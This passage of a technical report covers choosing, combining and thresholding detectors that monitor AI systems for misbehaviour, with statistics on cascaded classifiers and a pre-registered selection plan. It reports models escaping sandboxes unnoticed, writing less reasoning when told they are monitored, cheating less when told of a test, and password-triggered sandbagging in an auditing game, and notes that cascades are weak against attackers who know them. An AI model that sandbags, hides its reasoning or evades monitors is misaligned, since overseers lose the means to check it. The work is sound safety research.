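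A stricter threshold catches fewer bad transcripts. Under the same normal curves, a detector with an AUC of 0.99 catches 83% of them when it is allowed to flag 1% of good transcripts, and 53% when it is allowed to flag 0.063%. Whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how the evidence is spread over the detectors. The table shows the share of bad transcripts that 16 independent detectors catch at a total false-positive rate of 1%.

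| Detectors | Average of scores | Any detector fires |
|---|---|---|
| One with an AUC of 0.99, 15 at chance | 7% | 53% |
| All 16 with an AUC of 0.70 | 74% | 10% |

Averaging suits detectors that each pick up a weak sign of the same behaviour. When the detectors are specialists and only one responds to a given threat, the any-detector rule is more suitable. It therefore suits a deployer who expects one of several known threats but does not know which one.

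### Inexpensive combinations in practice

The best published evidence on combining detectors comes from Anthropic and concerns people who try to extract dangerous weapons information from a model. In Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a cheap detector screens every prompt and passes only the suspicious ones to an expensive classifier. The cost per harmless prompt is

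cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the large classifier and passes on 5% of harmless prompts, the two together use 5.1% of the compute the large classifier would use alone on those prompts. In tests, the best first stages reduced compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance.

Such a cascade raises an alarm only if both stages do, so it can't catch anything that the second stage would miss at the same threshold. Yet it sometimes did slightly better than the second stage alone. The researchers think this is because the two stages make different errors. If the first stage removes many false alarms and few true ones, the second stage can use a lower threshold without exceeding the allowed false-positive rate.

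They measured performance only at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, because ordinary AUC is a poor guide to performance at strict thresholds. On the normal curves, at a false-positive rate of 1%, an AUC of 0.70 corresponds to catching 6% of bad transcripts, and an AUC of 0.77 to catching 10%. A deployer who plans to use a strict threshold should compare detectors at that threshold.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) averaged the scores of a probe and a small separate classifier. On about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was not in the training data, the average let through fewer attacks than either detector alone. Averaging two separate classifiers helped much less, and their scores were more strongly correlated. The researchers tuned the weights on the test set, so the reported result is slightly optimistic, but equal weights did almost as well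 and require no tuning.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* also describes a production version, in which a probe screened all traffic and passed about 5.5% of it to a second stage that used a weighted average of the probe's score and its own. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest system. The new system's rate is lower, but if the two were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the new one would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The reduction in computation is much clearer, since the new system needed 3.5% as much as the oldest one.

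*Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* reports a gain from varied monitors that also involves selection, since its best group of three is one of the 220 that 12 monitors can form. An equal-weight average of all acceptable candidates, fixed in advance, avoids searching for the best group.

### What can break a sound choice

A detector that was the right choice for the tested scenarios can still fail in use, because the deployed system may misbehave in several ways at once. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring should reveal. If the good transcripts are the same, a detector's AUC on a mixture of bad behaviours is the weighted average of its AUCs on each. With equal parts of S1 and S3, A gets 0.75 and B gets 0.72. The best detectors for each scenario average 0.835, but no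 single detector achieves that on the mixture. As a deployment contains more kinds of bad behaviour, there is less to gain from matching the detector to the scenario and a stronger case for combining detectors.

A threshold chosen before deployment can be wrong even if the detector works. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set their thresholds to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. On production traffic, the oldest system refused 0.073% and its successor 0.038%, so lower thresholds could have caught more attacks while staying within the 0.1% limit. A threshold can also turn out to be too low. In one case, an update to the monitored model raised a probe's false-positive rate from 1% to 15%. A deployer should set the threshold on traffic from the actual product and check it after every update.

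Behaviour can also change once the detector is known. The attackers in the study of low-compute first stages knew nothing about the detectors, and the study warns that its results may not hold against attackers who do. A cascade is especially vulnerable because an input that gets past the weak first stage never reaches the strong one. AI systems can also react to monitoring. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

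AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's article on the report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. This leaves less evidence for monitors that read a model's reasoning.

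Monitors that read only actions did worse too. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a system can do. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards off, escaped the least protected sandbox without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of all episodes, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of episodes. These results are a reason to compare monitors again for each new model, because monitors that read reasoning and monitors that read actions may not get worse by the same amount.

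### Models that suspect a test

Comparing detectors requires examples of bad behaviour, and a model may not produce them if it suspects it is being tested. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. In Anthropic's own audit, evidence from inside the model linked the suspicion to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), who discusses this figure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic published little about how large the effect on behaviour was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

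In a small experiment in one test environment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative.

A drop of that size would make a detector comparison less reliable. Out of 300 runs, the number of bad examples would fall from 102 to 21, doubling the standard error of an AUC near 0.7 from 0.033 to 0.066. The remaining bad examples would also be unusual, because they come from runs in which the warning made no difference. If suspicious models behave well, a detector can also get a high AUC by treating signs of suspicion as signs of honesty. It would lose that advantage in real use, where fewer transcripts contain such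 signs.

As a precaution, the deployer can run each test scenario with and without a line announcing that it is a test. If the detectors rank the same either way, suspicion of being tested probably matters little for the choice. If the ranking changes, the deployer should give more weight to the version that looks more like real use.

### A blind test of sandbagging detection

Few evaluations require people to commit to an answer before they learn the truth. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one run at AISI with partners from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five language models. Two, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The other three were harmless, but two of those produced odd text, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language, that was meant to cause false alarms.

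A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging. To meet the standard set in advance, it had to assign a credence of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each harmless model, and give readable evidence for every accusation. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

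| Model | Truth | Credence, phase 1 | Credence, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. If its credences are treated as suspicion scores, their AUC is 0.33 in the first phase and 0.58 in the second. Yew was a copy of the team's trusted reference model, padded with layers that do nothing. These numbers are only an illustration because they come from five models and one blue team, and Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its credences to meet the winning conditions.

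The blue team's main problem was deciding which detector to believe, and it had in effect chosen one using a scenario that differed from the final game. Reading transcripts had worked fairly well in a trial game, where it exposed one of two sandbaggers and the team accused no harmless model. It stopped working in the final game, where the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model.

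The probes pointed clearly to Cedar on many tests, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on it. The probes also reacted to the double negatives, and they raised suspicion of Maple because the team had calibrated them on a small set of ordinary chats. Maple's raised scores disappeared when the team used a larger and more varied set. It did help to plan a check in advance, in which the team asked each model to sandbag on purpose and looked at whether the probe's scores rose. Oak's scores didn't rise, so the team rightly ignored that probe.

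The most useful method in the second phase was training a model on one correct solution and checking whether its test score jumped. This exposed Cedar and would probably have exposed Oak, whose score on the relevant test later rose by 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time. The method can raise false alarms, since a harmless model also improved by ten points on one test. Taylor and colleagues warn that a method's success after the answers are known is not strong evidence that it would have worked beforehand.

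### A written commitment

A deployer can avoid some of these problems by writing down, before the final test, how it will choose a detector and what would overturn that choice. The following commitment continues the running example. It assumes that the scores of A and B have a correlation of 0.5, and that the team has results for S1 to S4 but not for a fifth scenario, S5, which resembles the planned deployment.

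| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidates | D, A, B and the equal-weight average of A and B, all in frozen versions |
| Information allowed | AUCs in S1 to S4 and a one-paragraph description of the deployment. No transcripts or scores from S5 |
| Rule | Highest mean AUC over S1 to S4 among candidates that never fall below 0.70 |
| Tie-break | If two means are within 0.01, take the candidate with the higher minimum, then the cheaper one |
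| Resulting choice | The average of A and B, with a mean of 0.77 and a minimum of 0.75. The rule excludes A and B because of their minimums |
| Threshold | Flags 1% of 5,000 good transcripts from a pilot of the same product |
| Baseline | D, with a threshold set in the same way |
| Sealed test | S5, with 200 bad and 200 good transcripts. Someone outside the team holds them and scores only the chosen detector and D |
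| Result that revokes the choice | If the average has a lower AUC than D on S5, the team installs D |
| Later checks | If the weekly share of flagged traffic leaves the range from 0.5% to 2%, or the monitored model changes, the team sets a new threshold |

The rule combines the two standards discussed above by selecting the candidate with the best average among those whose minimum is no worse than D's. D always qualifies, so the rule always produces a choice. The list leaves out matching by description because four scenarios are too few to show that anyone matches well enough to beat the average.

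The sealed test can catch a large mistake but not a small one. If the errors of the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of their difference is about 0.026. If the average is really 0.068 better than D, as in S1 to S4, the test revokes it by chance less than 1% of the time. If it is really 0.05 worse, the test revokes it about 97% of the time. If the two are equally good, the test is as likely to revoke the average as to keep it, but then the choice hardly matters. Naming D as the replacement in advance keeps the team from searching for a new winner on S5.

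Publishing the full document could help someone evade the monitor. The team can instead leave a dated copy with an outside party or publish a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from the file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the file's contents, but it no longer matches if anyone edits the file. The outside party could be the kind of evaluator that *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes. Such evaluators would work inside an AI company and test its claims about its monitors, including claims that they cover every internal deployment and would detect a rogue agent. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.
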